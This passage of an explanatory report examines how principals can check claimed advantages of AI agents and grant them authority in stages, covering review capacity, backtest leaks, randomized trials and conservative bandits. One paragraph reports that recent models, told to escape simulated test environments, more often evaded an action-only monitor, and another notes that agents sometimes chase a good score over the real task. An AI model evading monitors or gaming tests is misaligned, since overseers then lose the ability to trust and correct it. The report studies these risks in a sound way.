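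Other studies can reach more positive conclusions because they use a different comparison. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher with AI than they did alone, but a principal deciding whether to pay for a human reviewer needs to know how the AI performs without one.

These studies mostly measured average performance, so they don't show that reviewers are useless against rare serious errors. A firm could let its reviewer stop a possible disaster but not adjust ordinary orders. If the reviewer's adjustments cost the firm an average of $3 per order, reviewing 1,000 orders would cost $3,000, while reviewing only the riskiest 100 would cost $300. *AutoAnalysis* found better results in experiments that divided the work in a similar way, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

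### Review capacity

Even a useful reviewer can handle only so many decisions. Azevedo gives a formula for the share of an agent's output that someone must review to reach a quality target. If a share r of the output gets a review, the final success rate is

raw success rate + (1 − raw success rate) × catch rate × r.

Suppose the agent is right 55% of the time, a reviewer catches and corrects 65% of its errors, and the target is 80%. Then

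r = (0.80 − 0.55) ÷ (0.45 × 0.65) = 0.25 ÷ 0.2925 = 0.85.

The reviewer must look at about 85% of the output. Reviewing everything would raise the success rate only to 84%, so a target of 90% would be impossible.

If the agent makes 400 decisions a day and each review takes five minutes, reviewing 85% of them takes about 28 hours a day, which is work for roughly four full-time reviewers. Doubling the decisions would require four more reviewers. If the firm instead asked the same four people to work twice as fast and their catch rate fell to 50%, even reviewing every decision would bring the success rate to only 77.5%.

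This is a risk because reviewing AI output is hard to speed up. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with AI-generated code, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

A better agent needs much less review. With a raw success rate of 70%, the required share falls from 85% to 51%. Targeting review at the decisions most likely to be wrong reduces it further, since the formula assumes no such targeting. In management research, the span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues point out that firms will need an equivalent figure for AI agents, the number one expert can oversee without becoming too tired to catch errors.

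### AI reviewers

The obvious way to increase review capacity is to have another AI system do the checking. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the cost of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks has been falling about 13-fold a year. As checks get cheaper, it becomes worth paying to check more decisions.

Suppose the stock-ordering firm keeps its employee's checks on the riskiest 100 orders and adds an AI reviewer for the other 900. The AI costs 30 cents per order and catches 40% of serious errors. It saves the firm $640 a year and costs $270, which raises the firm's net advantage from $4,600 to $4,970. But if the AI also flags 45 sound orders that the employee must examine at $6 each, that $370 gain falls to $100.

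The AI reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots, as the AI chief executive did in Anthropic's shop. Two independent reviewers who each catch half of all errors will together catch 75%. If the second misses everything the first misses, they will catch only 50%. At 30 cents per check, the firm's AI reviewer has to catch at least 17% of the errors in the 900 orders to pay for itself. It could catch 40% of artificial errors in tests and still miss nearly all the errors this agent makes.

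Auditing an agent with a different company's model may help, but it does not guarantee independence. Vaccaro and colleagues had an agent from a different model family audit their automated analysis, but warned that the two might still make similar errors.

Lijo tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of one-page financial briefs, some of which contained a planted wrong figure. According to its instructions, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error counted as 600 minutes lost, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The reviewer mostly followed this logic. It usually checked nothing when told that 2% of briefs were wrong, and checked everything when told 10% or more.

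However, the reviewer was easy to mislead. When 30% of briefs were wrong and the reviewer was told so, no errors got through. When its instructions falsely put the rate at 3%, it skipped checking entirely in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Telling it that the 3% was unverified barely helped. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its checks exposed, so all the missed errors came from too little checking.

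That makes the problem easier to fix than shared blind spots, because software can force a reviewer to check every figure. But this experiment tested only one model looking for simple planted errors. In another part of the experiment, a cheaper model's drafts contained no errors, so adding the reviewer only made the work more expensive. The pair cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

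*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. These results matter more for monitoring an agent that has a reason to hide what it is doing than for catching an accident, such as an extra zero in a stock order.

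A lower price does not make checks better at catching errors. If the price of the firm's AI checks fell 13-fold, to about 2 cents each, a reviewer that caught only 10% of errors would save $160 a year for $21. The reviewer would be well worth using, but the firm would still expect to lose $1,440 of the original $1,600 to serious errors in those 900 orders.

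## How to check a claimed advantage

A principal often first hears about an agent's advantage from the company that sells the agent. Before paying for the agent and for people to oversee it, the principal needs to know how well the evidence supports the claim.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table lists common kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. A backtest replays past data to calculate what an agent or rule would have earned.

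| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's own figures | Almost nothing, unless the seller publishes the data | Invented or selected results, an easy comparison |
| Backtest | Failure under the past conditions it covers, if the replay is sound | Information from the future, a strategy fitted to the past |
| Live record kept by the seller | Information from the future | Selective reporting, luck, unusually good conditions |
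| Live record kept by an outsider | Selective reporting as well | Luck, unusually good conditions, differences between the agent's users and everyone else |
| Randomized trial | Those differences as well, apart from chance | Rare errors, different results elsewhere or after an update |

A seller's figures for a model can be much better than those from an outside test. The software company Epic sold American hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. An outside test found only 0.63, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. In that test, the model's improvement over guessing was at most half of what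 Epic had reported. Epic's figures may have been correct for other hospitals, since patients and definitions of sepsis vary, but a hospital needs to know how the model does on its own patients.

A live record can't contain information from the future. But as Wang points out, each trading day happens only once. Nobody can rerun a live test for a later model, and two agents are comparable only if they traded on the same days. A seller can also run 20 accounts and publish only the best one. An outsider can prevent this by registering every account before the test starts and reporting all of them.

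The agent's users may still differ from everyone else. Suppose shops that use an ordering agent earn $5,000 a year more than shops that don't. If those shops earned $4,000 more before they got the agent, the agent probably accounts for only about $1,000 of the gap. Assigning the agent to shops at random solves this problem, because the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured.

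The ranking assumes that each kind of evidence is about equally well made. A three-week trial in ten shops could easily miss a real advantage. A backtest on thousands of old invoices can be very good evidence if the model has never seen them, because the right way to handle an invoice, unlike a stock price, rarely depends on later events.

### Information from the future

Look-ahead is information in a backtest that was not available when the decision was made. Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, includes several tests of how it gets in and how much it matters.

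One test used a simple rule that buys a stock for a day after a headline reports that the company beat earnings estimates or raised its outlook, and bets against the stock after the opposite news. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date. If a company announces good results at 4:05 p.m., the backtest matches the headline to that day's closing price, which the market set at 4:00, so the simulated purchase uses a price from before the news.

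On 2026 data with headlines matched by calendar date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade, or $32 on a $10,000 trade. When Wang matched headlines by publication time and traded at the next morning's open, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the close. Trading on them earned 103.0 basis points per headline when they were matched by calendar date and lost 8.3 when they were matched by publication time. If each of those headlines led to one trade, the other 266 trades in the calendar-date backtest lost an average of about 15.5 basis points, so the whole profit came from the matching error.

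Both halves of the error are needed to inflate returns. In another test, Wang let AI agents see the evening's headlines before they decided but still filled their orders at the next morning's open. The agents' returns did not improve, because the opening price already reflected the news. A buyer checking a backtest should therefore ask when the agent received each piece of information and what price it traded at.

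When an AI model is tested on past periods, its training text can also give it information from the future. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 means exactly the right order and 0 means no relationship. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation was only 0.25, and the 95% interval included zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also recalled 2022 well, with a correlation of 0.52, while the small Llama 3.2 3B recalled essentially nothing.

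Remembering a period does not necessarily help an agent trade in it. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better when it could see the real company names. Across 43 pairs of runs, agents that saw real names and dates returned 1.3 percentage points more than agents that didn't, but they also held more of the market. The memory test therefore shows only that a 2022 backtest of this model could be misleading.

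Other researchers have found larger effects. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes a study called "Profit Mirage," in which the best trading agents lost at least half their performance when tested on periods after their training data ended. The agents had likely relied on memory of the earlier period, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove this, because the later market may have been harder to trade.

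A model trained only on text from before the test period would avoid leaks, but such models tend to be weak. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, add that optimizing a system makes leaks worse. A developer who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the best backtest will tend to pick the prompt that best exploits the leaked information. Koijen and Levy propose instead testing AI systems in real time on how well they explain a stock's movement around an earnings announcement, using only what was known at that moment. A system that can explain a movement as it happens may still be unable to profit from it, and an advantage may shrink as other investors adopt AI.

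Software can check for some leaks of future information. Wang's check takes a finished run, replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, and replays the agent's recorded orders. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, information from the future must have reached it.

To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs. One matched headlines by calendar date, and another showed the agent each stock's return for the next day. The original check caught 36 of the 48 leaks. It missed all the single-day leaks in the 2026 runs because the agents decided only every fifth trading day, and none of the three fixed days it tested in that period was a decision day. After Wang moved the tests to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms in 24 leak-free replays.

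Without the planted leaks, the original check would have passed the 2026 runs, and nobody would have known that the pass meant little. Even the improved check can't detect memory, because it examines only what the agent was shown, so a backtest of a language model needs both a test for leaks and a test for memory.

### JPMorgan's backtest

In July 2026, JPMorgan strategists published a backtest of eight AI agents that divide money between stocks and bonds. They base the split on whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic classify the market as "Goldilocks" (good growth without much inflation), reflation, stagflation or risk-off. Over two decades, the best agent beat a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds by 0.7 percentage points a year, according to Finance News Network's *JPMorgan Tests AI for Ambitious Capital Allocation*. All eight agents beat that portfolio and the bank's rule-based model,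 according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026).

On a $20,000 account, a lead of 0.7 percentage points is worth $140 a year before subtracting the agent's price. The best agent also had lower volatility than the 60/40 portfolio, so its lead did not come simply from taking more risk.

But an agent could get a lead of this size just by remembering that 2008 was a terrible year for stocks, which any model trained on ordinary text has read. US stocks lost about 37% that year and US bonds gained about 5%, a gap of 42 points. An agent that moved a third of its portfolio from stocks to bonds for that year, and otherwise copied the 60/40 portfolio, would have beaten that portfolio by 14 points. Spread over 20 years, and ignoring compounding, that is 0.7 points a year.

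This doesn't show that the agents used such knowledge, but Shaw reported that the strategists themselves could not rule it out. A useful next test would be to hide the dates and rescale the prices, as Wang did, although a model might still recognize a crash as famous as 2008 from the price pattern alone.

The agreement among the eight agents is also weaker evidence than it looks. If eight unskilled agents each had an independent 50% chance of beating the 60/40 portfolio, all eight would do so only once in 256 tries. But these agents faced the same 20 years and used models from two companies, so one lucky or remembered decision could have helped all of them. The 0.7 figure comes from the best of the eight, so it probably overstates what that agent would earn in future.

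A live record would remove the problem of memory, but it would take far too long to confirm an advantage of 0.7 points a year. If the yearly gap between the agent and the 60/40 portfolio had a standard deviation of 3 points, the basic rule for track records would require (2 × 3 ÷ 0.7)², or about 73, years of data.

JPMorgan's strategists warned that the result came from historical simulations and did not show that AI could consistently beat the market. PYMNTS reported that they wrote they were "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent." They also advised investors not to accept an AI's overconfident answers uncritically, and to use agents only within a well-defined investment process. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* adds that the bank acknowledged the risks of market manipulation and of many investors making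 the same trades. A backtest can't measure the second risk because it assumes that trades by the agent and everyone copying it would not have changed past prices.

### Missing outcomes

Some records lack the outcomes that matter most. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody sees whether that person would have returned to court after being released, so nobody can tell whether an algorithm that recommended release was right. The same problem arises with any agent whose decisions determine which outcomes appear, such as an agent that rejects loan applications.

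If released, detained defendants might have behaved differently from released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have detained them for something that isn't in the data, such as how they acted in the courtroom.

Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which analyzed more than half a million cases from New York City. Courts there assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges released many more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 80, and 14 of them fail to return.

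The algorithm ranks the 90 people the lenient judge released and picks the ten riskiest to detain. If six of those ten failed to return, the remaining 80 include 12 who failed to return. The algorithm has then released as many people as the strict judge, with two fewer failures. Every outcome in this comparison is known because the lenient judge released all 90. The two judges also received similar defendants, so the difference is not due to the strict judge having harder cases.

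Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 25% without detaining more people, or detain up to 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. These figures require more assumptions than the example does. Releasing someone whom the judges had detained requires an estimate of what that person would have done, which Kleinberg and colleagues based on similar defendants whom judges had released. The judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime, so a lower rate of missed court dates does not by itself make the algorithm's decisions better.

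Kosuke Imai, Zhichao Jiang and colleagues (2023) analyzed a randomized experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge received a risk score, calculated from the defendant's age and criminal history, only in randomly selected cases. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterward. It may have led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high risk scores, but the evidence was weak.

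Random assignment can also get around the missing outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and an unknown number T in each would fail to return if released.

| | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and returned | 680 | 655 |
| Released and failed to return | 120 | 125 |
| Detained | 200 | 220 |

With the score, 1,000 − T people would have returned if released, and 680 of them were released, so the judge detained 320 − T people unnecessarily. Without the score, the figure is 345 − T. Nobody knows T, but it cancels when one figure is subtracted from the other. The score prevented 25 unnecessary detentions and five mistaken releases. (In a real experiment, T would differ slightly between the groups by chance.)

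Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in a 2025 paper on the same experiment. They found that the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the score alone would have made them less accurate. The second comparison is harder because the score would have released some people whom the judge detained, so the data give only a range for the score's accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues used a more complex algorithm in a different city, so the two results don't conflict, but this one shows why a principal can't assume that an algorithm will beat the person now making the decision.

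A business can sometimes pay to see the missing outcomes. Suppose an agent rejects 2,000 loan applications a year. The lender picks 100 of them at random and lends each applicant $1,000 anyway. A repaid loan earns $100 and a failed one loses $1,000, so lending to this group is profitable if fewer than 9.1% fail. If 20 of the 100 fail, the 95% interval is about 12 to 28%, and the lender can conclude that the agent was right to reject these applicants as a group. The test then costs $12,000, which is the $20,000 lost on failed loans minus the $8,000 earned on the rest. If only five fail, the lender makes $4,500 and learns that its agent was turning away good customers. A court could not reasonably run a similar test by releasing people at random.

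### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is the best model for proving that an AI system improves decisions. Its final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues). From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan, which was the existing procedure and therefore the right default. In the other group, an AI system sorted scans for reading by one radiologist or two (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

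Screening has its own missing outcomes, because women with a clear result don't usually have further tests. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening. Sánchez gives these figures:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
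| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The third row is calculated from the first two. With AI, screening found 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI. The improvement was statistically significant, and the last row shows that it did not come from more false alarms. The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

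The trial is convincing because it compared the AI with real practice, on new patients, and followed the women long enough to find cancers that screening had missed. But it did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, and that decline could have been chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening anyway. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Longer follow-up would help distinguish these two groups.

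Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial does not show that the AI could safely read scans alone. A trial tests only the comparison it randomizes. In another randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital that looked only at the first two figures would conclude that the model was of little use. But these were written cases, so the 92% doesn't show how the model would do with real patients.

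Sánchez describes a study in which an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist. The system detected 87.2% of the people who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. The study compared these results with targets set in advance and did not randomly assign some patients to an eye doctor, so it is good evidence of the system's accuracy but not of an advantage over the usual procedure.

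### Quality that buyers cannot judge

For some services, the buyer never finds out how good the work was. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these credence goods, because the buyer must take their quality on trust. A driver whose car works after a repair may never know whether it needed the new part. A firm that has an AI agent prepare its tax returns may never learn that a better return would have saved it $3,000.

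A long track record of satisfied customers is weak evidence of a credence good's quality. The firm needs another way to judge the work, and there are four main ones.

The first method is to have an expert audit a random sample of the agent's work. If a tax adviser reviews 100 of the agent's 2,000 returns at $100 each and finds errors in eight, the error rate is probably between 3 and 13%. To compare the agent with the old procedure, the adviser should also review some returns prepared by employees, without knowing which ones the agent prepared. The $10,000 spent on the agent's sample is part of the cost of overseeing the agent. An audit of this size is useful for finding common errors but will usually miss rare ones, and its accuracy depends on the auditor's skill.

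Planted test cases avoid the second problem, because the person who plants them knows the right answer. In a study published in 2020, Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient with healthy teeth to 180 dentists in Zurich, and 28% recommended unnecessary treatment. A real patient could not have detected the unnecessary treatment from the result, since the teeth would have been fine afterwards too. A firm can test an agent the same way, with invented invoices that contain known errors. AI agents sometimes pursue a good score instead of the task it is meant to measure, so the test cases should be indistinguishable from ordinary work.

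A second opinion can also show roughly how many errors nobody has found. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a set of contracts and another, working separately, finds 15, including ten of the first reviewer's 20. The second reviewer caught half of the errors the first one found, which suggests that 15 is about half of the total. The contracts then contain about 30 errors:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

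Together the reviewers found 25, so about five remain unfound. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss different things. If they are AI models with the same blind spots, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

A vendor can also offer a guarantee. Suppose it promises to pay $2,000 for each serious error its agent makes in a stock order. If the agent makes four serious errors per 1,000 orders, the guarantee costs the vendor an average of $8 per order. A rival whose agent makes 12 would have to pay $24 per order, so it could not profitably offer the same guarantee at the same price. A vendor's willingness to offer one is therefore evidence of quality, even to a buyer who can't judge the agent. But a guarantee works only if someone can prove that an error happened and the vendor has enough money to pay. For a pure credence good, the buyer would still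 need audits to know when to make a claim.

### Rules on advertised performance

The law gives buyers some protection against false claims. In the United States, registered investment advisers have had to follow a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) marketing rule since November 2022. An adviser that advertises returns before fees must generally show returns after fees just as prominently. Advisers can advertise hypothetical performance, including backtests, only if they have policies to ensure that it is relevant to the intended audience, and they must explain its assumptions and risks. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that advisers generally would not be able to use hypothetical performance in advertisements to the general public.

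The first case under the rule shows why the assumptions matter. In 2023 the SEC charged Titan, an investment adviser, with advertising "annualized" returns of up to 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy. The figure assumed that the strategy's first three weeks would repeat all year. A gain of only about 21% every three weeks compounds to 2,700% in a year. Titan agreed to pay more than $1 million without admitting or denying the findings. Later that year, nine other advisers paid a combined $850,000 for putting hypothetical performance on their public websites without the required policies.

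Regulators have also acted against false claims about AI itself. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000. Delphia had said it used AI to analyze its clients' data and predict which companies would succeed, but according to the SEC it had never built that capability. A seller's figures may therefore not even show that the AI exists.

Outside investing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have evidence for a claim before they advertise it. DoNotPay, which called its product a "robot lawyer," agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was only 53% accurate in independent tests on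 general text. Workado had developed it mainly with academic writing, so the 98% figure did not apply to buyers checking other kinds of text.

These rules have gaps. The SEC's marketing rule covers registered advisers, so a company that only sells trading software may fall outside it, although general fraud laws still apply. Enforcement also tends to come after customers have paid. Even an honest advertisement can leave out much of what a buyer needs. The marketing rule requires advisers to report returns after fees, but it doesn't require them to compare those returns with an index fund's, count the hours a customer will spend watching the agent, or subtract the expected loss from rare serious errors.

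## How much authority to give, and in what steps

Checking a vendor's claims rarely settles whether an agent would beat the default, so principals can let the agent decide only some matters at first and widen its authority as evidence comes in.

### Forms of partial authority

| Form | What the principal risks | What the principal learns |
|---|---|---|
| Running in parallel, without effect | The agent's price and the time spent comparing | How its decisions differ from the default's, and sometimes which were better |
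| A small share of decisions | Errors on that share | Real results, but slowly |
| A cap on size | Many small errors | Results of ordinary decisions only |
| Approval above a threshold | Errors below it, and those the reviewer misses | The same, plus what the agent proposes in large cases |
| Full authority, with a right to withdraw | Any error, until someone notices | Results of every kind of decision |

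The stock-ordering firm could record what the agent would have ordered while its old rule places the real orders, so no serious error by the agent could reach a supplier. But the firm would have to work out what the agent's orders would have earned. If it stocked 50 units and sold 30, it knows that 40 would have been enough. If it sold all 50, it doesn't know how many more customers would have bought, so it can't tell whether the agent's order of 70 would have earned more.

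Giving the agent a random tenth of the orders solves this problem. Without checks, expected losses from serious errors would be $800 a year instead of $8,000. But collecting the 625 orders needed for a convincing track record would take more than six years instead of seven and a half months.

A cap works well against mistakes like an extra zero. Suppose software blocks any order over three times the usual size and uses the old rule instead. This stops three of the four serious errors a year, saving $6,000, but also blocks ten sound orders worth $100 each, so the firm gains $5,000. The firm could instead send those 13 orders to an employee for approval, at $6 each or $78 in total. If the employee caught half the errors, the firm would gain $2,922. Approval is better than the block only if the employee catches more than about 85% of the errors. Either limit should apply to the day's total,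 or the agent could get around it by splitting a large order.

Authority can also depend on whether an action can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tighter limits on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider, than on reversible ones, such as drafting the email.

### A default with a gap above it

*Delegation without Priors* studies how much freedom to give a biased agent when the principal can't say which circumstances are likely. Suppose a firm is entering a new market, where the best monthly advertising budget could be anywhere from $0 to $100,000. The agent knows the best budget but always wants to spend $50,000 more. The firm's cost, in dollars, is the square of the gap between the actual and best budgets, measured in thousands of dollars. The firm wants to minimize its worst-case cost.

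If the agent chooses freely, it can miss by $50,000, which costs $2,500. A fixed budget of $50,000 has the same worst case, and no other fixed list of permitted budgets does better. Any list that lets the agent respond to what it sees leaves some circumstance in which the firm misses by at least $50,000.

The firm can improve on this by making the agent's freedom partly random. Say it sets the budget at $25,000 with a one-in-three chance, and otherwise lets the agent choose between $50,000 and $100,000. If the best budget is zero, the expected cost is

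1/3 × 25² + 2/3 × 50² = $1,875.

It is also $1,875 if the best budget is $50,000 or $100,000, and lower in between.

The optimal rule lowers the worst case to about $1,665. It always allows a default of $40,800 and never allows anything between that and $59,200. Sometimes it also allows a range above this gap, with random limits.

The gap between the default and the agent's range is necessary because the agent prefers a budget $50,000 above the best one, which is at least $50,000 even when the best budget is zero. If it could add $5,000 to the default, it always would. With the gap, it has to choose between the default and a much larger budget, and it leaves the default only if its preferred budget is closer to the bottom of the range. If this month's range starts at $80,000, the halfway point is $60,400, so the agent leaves the default only when the best budget is above $10,400.

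This screens out the weakest cases but doesn't remove the bias. Given the same two options, the firm would jump only if the best budget were above $60,400.

The firm can also run the rule in stages. It announces the bottom of the range, the agent keeps the default or applies for more, and a lottery decides whether to approve the application. *Delegation without Priors* compares this to the way large companies approve investments, where a project must show its value before it receives substantial money. (Companies normally use judgment at that point, not a lottery.)

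If b is the agent's bias as a share of the whole range, the default is b × (1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)) and the gap's width is b × e^(1 − 1/b). With a bias of $20,000 instead of $50,000, the gap shrinks to about $370 and the worst-case cost is $393, compared with $400 for full freedom, so the rule is useful mainly for strongly biased agents. The rule also ignores evidence about which circumstances are common, and when the firm has that evidence, a simple cap is often better.

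### Protecting the default while a record builds

In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns about an option only by trying it. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, added a limit on how much the learning may cost. Their fictional company wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any point. Its budget for experiments is

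revenue so far − 0.9 × what the default would have earned so far,

and this must never go below zero.

Suppose the default earns $100 a day, and the worst possible day under an AI agent earns nothing. Each default day adds $10 to the budget, while a day with the agent could use up $90.

| Day | Who decides | Revenue | Budget at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Default | $100 a day | $90 |
| 10 | Agent | $110 | $110 |
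| 11 | Agent | $60 | $80 |
| 12 | Default | $100 | $90 |
| 13 | Agent | $130 | $130 |

After day 11, the budget could not cover a worst-case day, so the company went back to the default for a day. Wu and colleagues' algorithm replaces the worst case with a cautious estimate of the agent's average, which rises as good results arrive. Once the company is confident that the agent averages at least $90 a day, using it no longer reduces the expected budget.

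The method can be too cautious at first and too permissive later. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) found that such algorithms often stay with the default for a very long time before they explore. After 900 days of the default, the budget would be $9,000, enough for 100 days in a row without revenue. A company with little cash would need the stricter limit in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), which applies to the expected result of every decision instead of the running total. Neither limit protects against an agent that can lose far more in a day than the company assumed possible.

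Other recent work requires the principal to know less. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) covers defaults whose value is uncertain. Suppose the agent earns between $95 and $115 a day and the default earns between $90 and $110. Going by those ranges alone, the agent could earn $15 less than the default. But if most of the uncertainty affects both equally, the agent might earn $2 to $8 more whatever the true figures are. Estimating the difference directly greatly reduced how often Cheng's algorithm had to return to the default. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers principals who can say which of two results they prefer but can't give either a numerical value.

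A principal can also wait to adopt an agent until a cautious estimate of its advantage is positive. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses the lower confidence bound,

average gain − z × standard error,

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence in a single candidate. Testing ten candidates raises z to about 2.58, because one of them may look good by luck.

After 625 orders with an average gain of $12, the stock-ordering firm's lower bound is 12 − 1.645 × 6 = $2.13, so the agent's ordinary decisions are probably better than the old rule's. But if the firm checks only its riskiest orders, the agent's price, the checks and the expected serious errors cost a total of $7.40 per order. The firm would need about 2,880 orders, or nearly three years, for the lower bound to exceed that.

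This rule treats adopting a bad agent as a much worse mistake than passing up a good one. That makes sense for a step that is hard to reverse, but the best estimate is a better guide for a small trial that the firm can end at any time.

Researchers now apply the same rule within AI systems. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), a language model can write several answers and select one, but it reverts to its existing behavior unless the lower bound shows an improvement. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) applies the rule to policies that coordinate several agents, and keeps the old policy if no candidate passes.

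An agent that changes often can pass every such check and still get worse at part of its job. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies AI systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Suppose a firm lets each update lower accuracy on any one type of invoice by up to two percentage points compared with the previous version. After ten updates, accuracy on foreign invoices could be 20 points lower, even if average accuracy rose every time. If the firm compares each update with the original version instead, the total loss on any type can't exceed two points plus measurement error.

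In Hamm and Zhang's experiments with language models, 13 of 30 runs without a check on each type of task got worse at some type along the way. The loss wasn't visible in any of the final versions, so a test at the end would have missed it. No run had such a loss when each type was checked against its starting level or its best level so far. However, the system accepts fewer updates under the stricter check.

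### A share of authority that moves with the evidence

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes blending the AI's recommendation with the existing process:

action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × existing process.

If the existing process would hold 60% in stocks, the AI recommends 90% and α is 0.25, the portfolio holds 67.5%. Blending suits amounts like this better than yes-or-no decisions such as whether to hire someone, which can't be split.

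Dixon's policy chooses α again each period. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of different market conditions, then weighs the expected gain from following the AI against several penalties. One of these is called Belief-at-Risk:

H × (1 + D) × C,

where H is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, D measures how much the probabilities have just changed, and C is the expected loss. Suppose a crash would cost ten points and its probability rises from 10% to 50%. Belief-at-Risk is then 1 × 1.51 × 5 = 7.6. If the probability rises again to 90%, the figure falls to 5.8, because the policy is now more certain, even though a crash is more likely. The other penalties would have to keep the AI's authority down in that case.

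Dixon tested the policy on 500 simulated markets for each of four kinds of AI.

| Average growth per year | Existing process | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad AI | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile AI that fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving AI | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect AI | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy prevented most of the damage from bad AI, but it captured only a third of the gain from perfect AI.

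Results were less encouraging when Dixon replayed past market data with stored AI outputs. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the policy raised the AI's authority from 26% to 76%, as intended. But the portfolio's risk-adjusted returns got worse, with its Sharpe ratio falling from 1.54 to −0.08.

Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler ones, and it came first overall. However, the ranking was partly based on a score that penalizes giving the AI authority in risky conditions, and the policy maximizes something close to that score. On the Sharpe ratio alone, the policy tied with a rule that follows the AI whenever its reported confidence is high enough. None of these tests used a live market.

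### A saver, a firm and a public body

| | Saver | Firm | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions to learn from | Few independent ones | Often thousands a year | Often many, but with some outcomes hidden |
| Power to audit | Own account history | Full records and test cases | Full records, plus courts and official auditors |
| Duties to others | Usually few | Owners, customers, staff | Everyone its decisions affect |
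| Ability to absorb loss | Low | Varies | Large budget, but errors can fall on individuals |

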